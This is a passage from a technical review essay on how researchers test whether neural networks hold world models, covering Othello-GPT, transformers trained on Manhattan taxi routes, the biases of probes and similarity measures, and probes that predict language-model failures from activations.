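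Statistical methods can derive abilities from data by extracting common factors from the scores of many models. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the factors are hard to interpret and change when new models are added, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Another approach is to predict failures from a network's activations, without any list of demands.

The analyst's choices are at least explicit, so other researchers can test them. In their main text, Burden and colleagues define the object permanence demand as the time the reward is hidden multiplied by the number of places it could be, so one second with six hiding places counts the same as two seconds with three. (The formula in their appendix uses the longest hiding time for every task, so only the number of places matters.) The paper offers no evidence that these cases are equally hard. Researchers could test this by varying the time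 and the number of places separately, which would also show how long an agent can keep track of a hidden object.

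## Transformers trained on taxi routes and Othello games

Researchers don't have to choose which demands to test when they study board games and street maps, because they can specify every possible state and legal move and compare a network with a complete answer key. Two such comparisons seem to give opposite results. Researchers found an accurate copy of the board inside a network trained on Othello, but networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan behaved as if the city had impossible streets.

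### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out who owns each square from a list of moves therefore requires replaying the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such a list. Its input used an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 playable squares and included no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one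 of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of an internal board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu later found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that even a version with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time. To look for the board itself, Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. MLP probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but over 25% wrong on an untrained network.

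The network's representation of the Othello board looked nonlinear only because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the current player, and found that the representation was linear.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
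|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

To see why this matters, let *m* be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is then

colour = *m* × *t*,

where +1 means black. If the activations contain *m*, a linear probe that reads it will name the right colour on every one of Black's turns and the wrong colour on every one of White's. Adding *t* doesn't help, because a weighted sum can't reproduce a product. An MLP probe can compute the product itself. The numbers fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to the 75% in the table.

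Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the MLP probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have relied on similar positions from its training. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and got an average of 0.10 errors.

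The network may not rely only on its internal representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes decode the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could decode the complete board. Most empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up, so a simpler rule may be enough by then. Changing the internal representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods.

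### Two tests of consistency

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's behaviour fits a single consistent world, without looking at its activations. The paper first shows that a program can make almost entirely legal moves without tracking the game. In its example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, and keeps no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

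Their own tests compare what can happen after different histories. Suppose a taxi starts in the northwest corner of a grid of streets with three rows and four columns of intersections. "South, east" and "east, south" both take it to the second intersection in the middle row, P, so anything that can follow one history can follow the other. If a model treats "east, east" as a reasonable continuation after the first history but nearly impossible after the second, it fails the test, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression.

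The other test, sequence distinction, uses histories that reach different places. "South, east, east" takes the taxi one intersection past P, to Q. All four directions are legal at both P and Q, so the next turn doesn't show whether the model tells them apart. But a taxi at P can drive east twice, while a taxi at Q would leave the grid on the second move. The test measures recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of differences in the model's behaviour that are real. If ten routes work from P but not from Q, and the model treats four of them that way, its recall is 40%.

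In both tests, a continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers generated 30 continuations of one history and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. The pair failed if any continuation contained a disallowed turn.

### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and turned them into routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest paths, one on random walks, and one on "noisy" shortest paths, which imitate traffic by changing the lengths of streets.

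| Training routes | Valid next turns (%) | Intersection read by probe (%) | Compression (%) | Distinction precision (%) | Distinction recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The figures for valid turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. By the usual standards, all three had learned the city. The shortest-path model found the shortest path on 97% of new trips. But it usually treated two routes to the same place differently, and it missed most of the real differences between places.

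The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the random-walk model's advantage. The noisy model was as large as the random-walk model and trained on 31 million routes, over ten times as many as the shortest-path model, but it did no better than the shortest-path model. Random walks contain loops and wrong turns that efficient routes leave out, so they show the model many more ways of reaching each intersection. In Baumgartner and colleagues' grid experiments, random walks also produced more map-like representations than shortest paths.

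The compression score is strict, so rare errors could explain the random-walk model's 50%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each continuation has 50 turns and each turn independently fails the check once in 2,000 times. Testing one pair on 30 continuations then involves 1,500 checks, and the pair passes with a probability of 0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 47%. The same model scored 100% when the researchers counted only the next turn. The 50% score still establishes that the model is not perfectly consistent.

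### The reconstructed street map

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They generated 6,400 routes between random intersections and traced them one turn at a time. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When a model made an illegal turn, the program added the false street that let the rest of the route continue furthest.

The map from the random-walk model contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets. To check whether a few errors could produce such a map, the researchers changed the label of a turn in some correct routes, so that the share of faulty routes matched the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

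This control rules out errors in naming a turn, but not a model that has a good map and loses track of its position on it. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the route still starts from the right intersection, so the program can repair the route with a short false street. A model that has lost track of its position will continue as if it were somewhere else. The program then has to join two distant points, and may well do so with a flyover.

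### Forced detours

Inconsistency matters in practice when something interrupts the usual route. Another test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The table gives the percentage of trips that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
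| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the researchers forced the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's success at the 75% level fell to 51%.

A driver couldn't rely on a shortest-path model that breaks down after so few interruptions. The result is less direct evidence about the model's internal map, because shortest paths contain no detours and each forced turn also gave the model a kind of history absent from its training data. The blind agents that learned a single house failed in a similar way when the house changed.

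### Random games and championship games

The Othello models show the same effect of training data. Li and colleagues had trained one network on random games and another on games from human championships. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests, including one with forced legal moves, on both networks.

| Training games | Compression (%) | Distinction precision (%) | Distinction recall (%) | Valid games with 10% random moves (%) |
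|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |

The first row supports the probe results, because the network with the clearest internal board also behaves almost exactly as if it had one. Li and colleagues had already found a gap between the two networks, although Vafa and colleagues think that earlier measures would have missed it. The championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best MLP probe on that network got 9.4% of board squares wrong.

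The comparison can't establish that expert play is bad training material, since the championship network trained on only about 112,000 games, against 20 million for the other network. The 1% threshold also puts it at a disadvantage, because a network that has learned to predict experts should give a terrible move a very low probability even when the move is legal, and the tests then count that move as forbidden. The forced-move result is harder to explain away, because the network had to produce only legal moves afterwards, and it rarely finished a game.

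### What a model reuses on a new task

A network may contain a fact and still fail to use it when learning something new. In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models on small new datasets and examined how they generalised. If a model has learned the state of a world, it should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state on any new task that depends only on that state.

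Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

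The researchers next fine-tuned the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

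The comparison model had an advantage, because the orbits may not reveal a planet's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. Its pull on the sun would be hard to detect, since the model received positions rounded to about 0.014 of the Earth-sun distance, and Jupiter moves our sun by only about a third of that. But a model that lacked only the planets' masses should still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas describes such a force.

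The failure may be specific to how the model received and processed its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that ordinary transformers lack some simple assumptions, including that space is smooth and that the recent past matters most. It reports that transformers with such assumptions built in learn a Newtonian model of the orbits.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models to predict it from the list of moves. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one never trained on Othello scored 0.71, where 1 means that games reaching the same board always get the same prediction. The Othello-trained model was worse at separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84), and it was especially likely to group boards with the same legal moves. In a related experiment, models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the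 boards they produced still had the correct set of legal moves.

This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe. They trained the probe on millions of games to find the directions that encode the board. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can use anything in the activations, including the move history and the list of legal moves, and it may use those first. The probe therefore shows that the board is available, but the fine-tuning test shows that the model more readily uses other information when it learns a new task.

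### A good map and a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) offers a different explanation of the taxi results. Based on the random-walk model's activations, it concludes that the model has an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of its position on it. This is similar to the problem of Yetman's traveller, who has a good map but lines it up the wrong way round.

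Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses this encoding of position, they placed the taxi one move from its destination, then changed the activations to encode another intersection, from which a different turn would reach the destination. The model chose that turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they encoded a random intersection instead. They also found evidence that the model encodes the streets, as a linear probe given the model's state and a legal turn identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time.

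The errors come largely from overlap between the codes. More than 4,500 intersections share a space of about 244 dimensions, so their directions can't all be far apart. When the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection may become the strongest, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar grouping by legal moves in Othello.

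The signal is weakest late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. States at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated to imitate the map test, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. This explains how a model can pass a probe and fail the consistency tests, since a probe's accuracy is averaged over mostly ordinary states, while one error in an unusual state is enough to make a whole route invalid.

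The compression test has the same weakness as a test of the map. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the correct shared intersection from all 146 pairs of histories they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. They also kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, and the compression score fell from 98% to 17%.

Their explanation is well supported but incomplete. When they strengthened the signal for the true position throughout each test, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, closing about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. Success with forced detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 52% to 69%. Either the repair was imperfect or these tests also expose other faults.

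The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Under Vafa and colleagues' formal definition, a model recovers a world only if it allows exactly the legal continuations after every possible history, so a single mistake means it fails. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which it says recent work has converged on, and requires only an internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed. The random-walk taxi model meets only the weaker definition. Beckmann and colleagues would rather ask which abilities a model has, such as representing streets, tracking its position and heading for a goal, and when each one fails. This is more useful to a researcher trying to repair the model, but a passenger still needs the whole route to be valid.

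These findings don't strengthen the case for the models trained on shortest paths. With Beckmann and colleagues' method, only 12.7% of intersections were reliably readable in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues had reported probe accuracies of 91% and 92% for these models. The two teams used different read-outs and scored them differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower figures fit the models' behaviour much better.

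Changes to training can improve consistency. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compression score of 71% on the random-walk data for a transformer trained to also predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues measured only 56% for a model trained with the same method. They suggest adding long rides with distant destinations to the training data. If compression then rose while the decoded map stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the original model's main problem was keeping track of its position.

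## Testing the probes themselves on tasks with known answers

Researchers knew every street in Manhattan, but they had no independent record of what the taxi models computed internally. So they couldn't check two read-outs that gave very different pictures of the same shortest-path model. One way to avoid this problem is to train networks on tasks where the experimenter knows which quantities the network has to compute. If a method misses one of those quantities, the method is at fault.

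### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of zeros and ones. If the list begins with A, W, X, Y and Z, the two answers are

easy = A,

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The easy feature copies one input. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd and 0 if even, so changing any one of the four changes its value. The remaining inputs in the list are noise.

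The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists. The researchers then examined the 64 activations in the last layer before the output, from which the network computes both answers by linear classification. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in these activations and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

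An invented example shows how a network can do equally well on two features that differ so much in size. Suppose the easy feature sets one activation to −3 or +3, and the hard feature sets another to −1 or +1. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variation. The sign of each activation is enough to identify its feature's value, so the network reads both features without error.

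Plots of the activations mostly show the larger feature. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a plot of the top two showed one cluster for each value of the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues deleted everything except these two directions, the network still got the easy feature right every time but was guessing on the hard one, and it needed at least four directions to do better. A t-SNE plot showed the hard feature somewhat better, but no longer did once the network also had to compute enough easy features. The absence of clusters for a feature in such a plot is therefore poor evidence that the network hasn't learned it.

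Probes have less trouble here because the network's final step is linear. A linear probe trained on the right labels could therefore read the hard feature too, but a researcher looking at the maps would have no reason to train one.

The amount of variation also doesn't measure how much a feature matters. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Pushing activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer to the hard question on every test input without changing its answers to the easy one, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one because its two values lie closer together.

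Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The networks normally learn the easy feature first. When the researchers taught them the hard one first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads it over directions that a search for the feature itself won't find. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

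A fixed adjustment can't correct for the bias, because the bias varies with the network and how it is trained. Other kinds of network showed similar biases, but ResNets, a common type of image classifier, represented the shape of a single object more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. With one common training method, moderate dropout produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to large models.

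The bias affects later learning too. The researchers trained new classifiers on the activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This may help explain why Othello models fine-tuned on small datasets used the list of legal moves more readily than the board.

### Similar activations, different computations

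Researchers often use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by correlating the distances in their similarity matrices. A high correlation means that both systems treat the same inputs as alike.

The invented network above moves one activation by ±3 for the easy feature and another by ±1 for the hard one. Inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, those that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart, and those that differ in both are about 6.3 apart. In a second network that computes only the easy feature, the same distances are 6, 0 and 6. In a third that computes only the hard feature, also with values of ±3, they are 0, 6 and 6. The correlations between the networks are as follows.

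| | Easy only | Easy and hard | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy only** | 1 | 0.998 | −0.50 |
| **Easy and hard** | 0.998 | 1 | −0.44 |
| **Hard only** | −0.50 | −0.44 | 1 |

The network that computes both features looks almost identical to one that can't answer the hard question at all, and quite different from one that answers it perfectly.

Conversely, two networks that compute the same thing can look different internally. Suppose both compute whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. The first network's two internal units detect "at least one is on" and "not both are on", and it outputs yes when both units are active. The second network's units detect "only X is on" and "only Y is on", and it outputs yes when either is active.

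| X, Y | First network's units | Second network's units | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | No |

The first network has identical activations for the two "yes" inputs, while its activations for the two "no" inputs are further apart than those for any other pair. The second network has the reverse pattern. The two networks always give the same answers, but the correlation between their pairwise activation distances is −0.79.

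Trained networks show both effects. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that models trained on an easy and a hard feature were most similar to models that used only the easy one. In the later experiments, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Measuring the angle between activations instead of the distance gave similar results. Lampinen and colleagues add that ignoring the size of a signal would create a new problem, because many of the small signals in a network are noise.

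RSA is still informative, because the two-feature network resembles the easy-only one as a result of a computation they share. But networks can differ in an important way despite a high score, or behave identically despite a low one.

### A network that needs one sum out of five

The networks in those experiments had to output every feature that the researchers looked for. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied quantities that a network needs to produce its output but never has to include in it.

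In each round of an invented game, a small recurrent network reads four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. In units of one twelfth, a total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 13 to 23 makes it "neutral", and 24 or more makes it "high". A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next board:

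| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network has to predict these odds. Training never gives it the five totals or the position of the switch.

Tsiokos trained linear probes to read each total from the activations, before and after the network's training.

| Total | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, needed | 26–37 | 97–98 |
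| Slots 2–5, not needed | 24–37 | 5–10 |

Training made the useful total much easier to decode and the others harder. When Tsiokos changed the game so that the prediction could depend on any slot, linear probes decoded all five totals with 88–95% accuracy. This fits the idea that a network organises its activations around what the task requires, although the two games also differ in other ways.

A probe with a hidden layer still read the other totals about 38% of the time, down from about 60% before training, so the linear probe's 5–10% doesn't mean that they were gone. The linear probe gave rare totals as much weight as common ones during its own training, which lowered its accuracy.

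The average prediction error was very small, at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knows the current board perfectly but nothing about earlier ones. Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories in which a high or low board comes first, followed by up to eight neutral ones, and scored each prediction by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true odds. The largest error was between 0.250 and 0.256 in all three networks. The two rows of the table above are exactly (1/4 + 0 + 1/4)/2 = 0.25 apart, so on its worst history each network did about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position. The largest error for the predictor with no memory was only 0.188.

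Failures like this may have little effect on an average because long runs of neutral boards are rare. Each board is neutral with probability 1/4, so the probability of eight in a row is 1 in 65,536.

Other errors clustered near the boundaries between categories. Tsiokos tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. The networks treated 473 of these boards as belonging to the wrong category, and 433 of the 473 had slot-1 totals of 11–13 or 23–25. Boards with such totals make up less than 4% of all boards. Errors this concentrated would barely change a probe's average accuracy, a measure that also failed to reveal the taxi models' inconsistencies.

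A network can also have information that doesn't reach its prediction. Tsiokos trained three networks to report the five totals on a separate output. The reports were mostly correct, but the networks still misread 331, 725 and 637 boards when predicting. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the prediction, these errors fell to 117, 43 and 39. Only the connection had changed, so this is good evidence that poor access to the totals caused many of the errors.

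Tsiokos concludes that uneven knowledge of the totals explains part of the uneven performance, but 19 of the 42 bad histories examined in detail remain unexplained. The study has a single author and covers one family of tasks, with networks of about 40,000 parameters and three training runs per condition. It shows that these separations can occur, but not how common they are in larger systems.

### A language model that passes and a probe that fails

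In the recurrent networks, the probes succeeded on the quantity the task needed. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) describes a case where the model did well but the probe didn't. Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-it read a list of rules for two branching paths, A and B, and had to choose the one with the better reward. It was right in 60 of 60 short problems and 48 of 60 longer ones. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before the answer also contained the path the model was about to reject.

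The probe had to pick the second location on the rejected path from six labels, and get it right in two versions of the same problem. Random guessing would succeed 1/36 (2.8%) of the time. On 293 pairs where the model had chosen correctly, the probe scored 2.0%, while a baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's answer scored 19.5%. Sion had fixed the criteria in advance and ran the test once, so the result counts as a clear failure of that probe.

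Later checks showed that the probe was unreliable. It compared the activations with a single code for each label, regardless of where the label appeared. It couldn't reliably identify even locations printed in the prompt, including the first one on the *chosen* path. Simpler probes could read which path the model would choose with 97–100% accuracy, so the activations did contain information about the decision.

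Sion replaced the fixed codes with activations from the point where the model reads each label, and the score rose to about 69%. This result was no more informative than the earlier failure, because only two labels belonged to the second step of a path, so a decoder could find the chosen label and pick the other. A control that did this scored 81.8%.

A third design removed this shortcut. The rejected branch split in two, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired problem swapped these outcomes. The rules that differed came after both labels, so the labels' activations were identical in the two problems. A decoder that had only those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer to both problems and be right on exactly one. To score reliably above 50%, a decoder would have to use the activations just before the answer.

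Before collecting the data, Sion switched from scoring pairs of answers against a chance rate of 25% to scoring single answers against 50%. Under the original rule, a pair counted as a success only if both answers were right. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two problems, and picks at random which problem gets which answer, gets both right half the time. In a simulation, such a decoder passed the original rule every time.

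In the first attempt at the new test, the probe still failed an accuracy check. It identified the first location on the chosen path only 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required, so Sion classified the result on the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe passed this check with 88.6% and read the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy. Its accuracy on the rejected path was 52.1%, which wasn't distinguishable from guessing.

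### What a failed probe means

Sion declines to conclude that the model doesn't represent the rejected path. The probe could read the chosen path, but the model might store the other one in a different form or at a different position. The confidence interval ran from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a small effect is possible. When the differing rules came before the labels in the prompt, the same kind of probe reached 70.3%, so the failure may depend on how the problem was laid out. The result also comes from one author, one model and one family of puzzles.

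How much a failure counts depends on how likely the probe was to succeed if the information was there. Sion decided against a larger confirmatory test partly because, if the true advantage over guessing was only two percentage points, the test would have had about a 35% chance of finding it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an effect of this size is as likely to be present as absent, and the test has a 2.5% chance of a false positive. After a failed test, the probability that the effect is absent would be

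0.975 / (0.975 + 0.65) = 60%.

The first failure should hardly change anyone's mind. With a 95% chance of finding the effect, the same failure would be strong evidence, because it would raise the probability to 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.05), or 95%.

Never inferring absence would also be a mistake, because then no result could count against a claim about a model's internal knowledge. Sion accepts that a negative result from a sensitive enough test should count against a specific hypothesis. For example, the final test is some evidence that the layer and position it examined held no strong signal in a form this probe could read.

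No probe can rule out every possible code. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation uses every intermediate result, but none can be read without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and neural networks probably tend to learn simpler codes. But the example proves that a system can use information systematically without storing it in a form that a linear probe can read.

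### Checking the instruments

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, which helps detect false successes but not failures like Sion's. Testing the probe on an untrained network catches another kind of false success, where the feature was already readable before training. In the experiments with easy and hard features, a linear probe could read the easy one from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a high score on that feature is not evidence that the network learned it. Similarity scores need the same baseline, because Hermann and Lampinen found that models resembled an untrained model more than they resembled one trained on a different task.

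Interventions can show that a network uses a feature, but researchers usually choose what to change using the same maps and probes that favour simple features. A strong intervention can also mask a second mechanism that normally contributes to the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Someone who had found only the easy feature in their network would notice that it couldn't explain the answers to the hard question, and would know to keep looking. Such a description is much harder to produce for a language model, whose range of behaviour is too large to list.

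Researchers can also plant a known feature or fault and see whether their method finds it. Tsiokos did this for an intervention meant to replace one slot's total and leave the other four unchanged. When the intervention was deliberately altered to disturb the other totals, a check for such changes detected them in 926 to 968 of 1,024 swaps, depending on the slot. In the trained networks, the unaltered intervention also changed another total in 188 to 436 of 1,024 swaps, so Tsiokos drew no conclusion from it about whether the networks used the totals.

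A planted feature is a fair test only if it is about as hard to find as the real one. Sion's probe passed its checks on the chosen path, which the model may represent more strongly than the rejected one. Researchers could also check the subspace comparison from the V-JEPA 2 study by running it on a network built to reuse direction when it judges plausibility.

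## Predicting failure from activations in language models and robots

Researchers can't list everything a large network computes, but they can easily record whether it succeeded and train a probe on that record. If the probe can detect a coming failure from the activations, the system could ask for help before giving a wrong answer or dropping a cup. Behavioural estimates of a competence boundary, such as Burden and colleagues', describe an agent across many tasks, whereas a probe scores a single question or attempt. It is hard to tell whether that score reflects the system's own limits or only that the input looks difficult or unusual.

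### Scoring a question before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on six open-weight language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, saved its activations at the last word of the prompt, and then let it answer. The probe is the direction from the average activations for wrongly answered questions, **m**₀, to the average for correctly answered ones, **m**₁:

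**w** = **m**₁ − **m**₀

score = (**h** − **m**) · **w** / ‖**w**‖,

where **h** is the activations for a new question and **m** is the midpoint between the two averages.

The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on other datasets without retraining.

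They compared it with two alternatives. One was asking the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The other was a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, instead of the tested model's activations. These are the AUROC scores, averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
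| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On the four factual datasets, the probe beat stated confidence for every model. But on arithmetic, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, beat the probe (0.91 against 0.84), so the probe may be less useful for stronger models.

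Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer. These questions tended to have even lower probe scores than those the models tried and got wrong, which suggests that the probe detects something like confidence.

The TriviaQA probe failed on GSM8K but worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so its failure does not extend to all mathematics. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contained some information about success that the TriviaQA probe did not capture. Perhaps the TriviaQA probe detects whether the model can recall something, while errors on word problems arise later, during the calculation.

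Whether a probe transfers depends on the model, even between factual datasets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with always guessing the more common outcome. In a Llama model, the probes beat this guess by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 points on others. In a Gemma model and a Qwen model, the probes did worse than the guess, on average, on datasets they weren't trained on.

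### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Training probes directly on mathematics works better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths and programming problems, again using activations from before the answer. One of the models they studied, GPT-OSS-20B, can reason for a short, medium or long time before it answers. It answered each maths problem five times, and the table shows how well different methods predicted whether its most common answer would be correct.

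| Reasoning | Problems solved (%) | Linear probe (AUROC) | MLP probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the signal is still present in a less linear form, because the MLP probe scored 0.76 at the highest level. But it scored only 0.67 at the medium level, so its results may be noisy. Alternatively, long reasoning may make the outcome depend more on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations.

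The same researchers compared how well probes predicted difficulty for students and for the model itself on about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Noisy labels may explain part of this gap, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five answers per problem. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for models that answered each problem 50 times.

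Even so, at all three reasoning levels, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's successes predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one mathematics dataset, this matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

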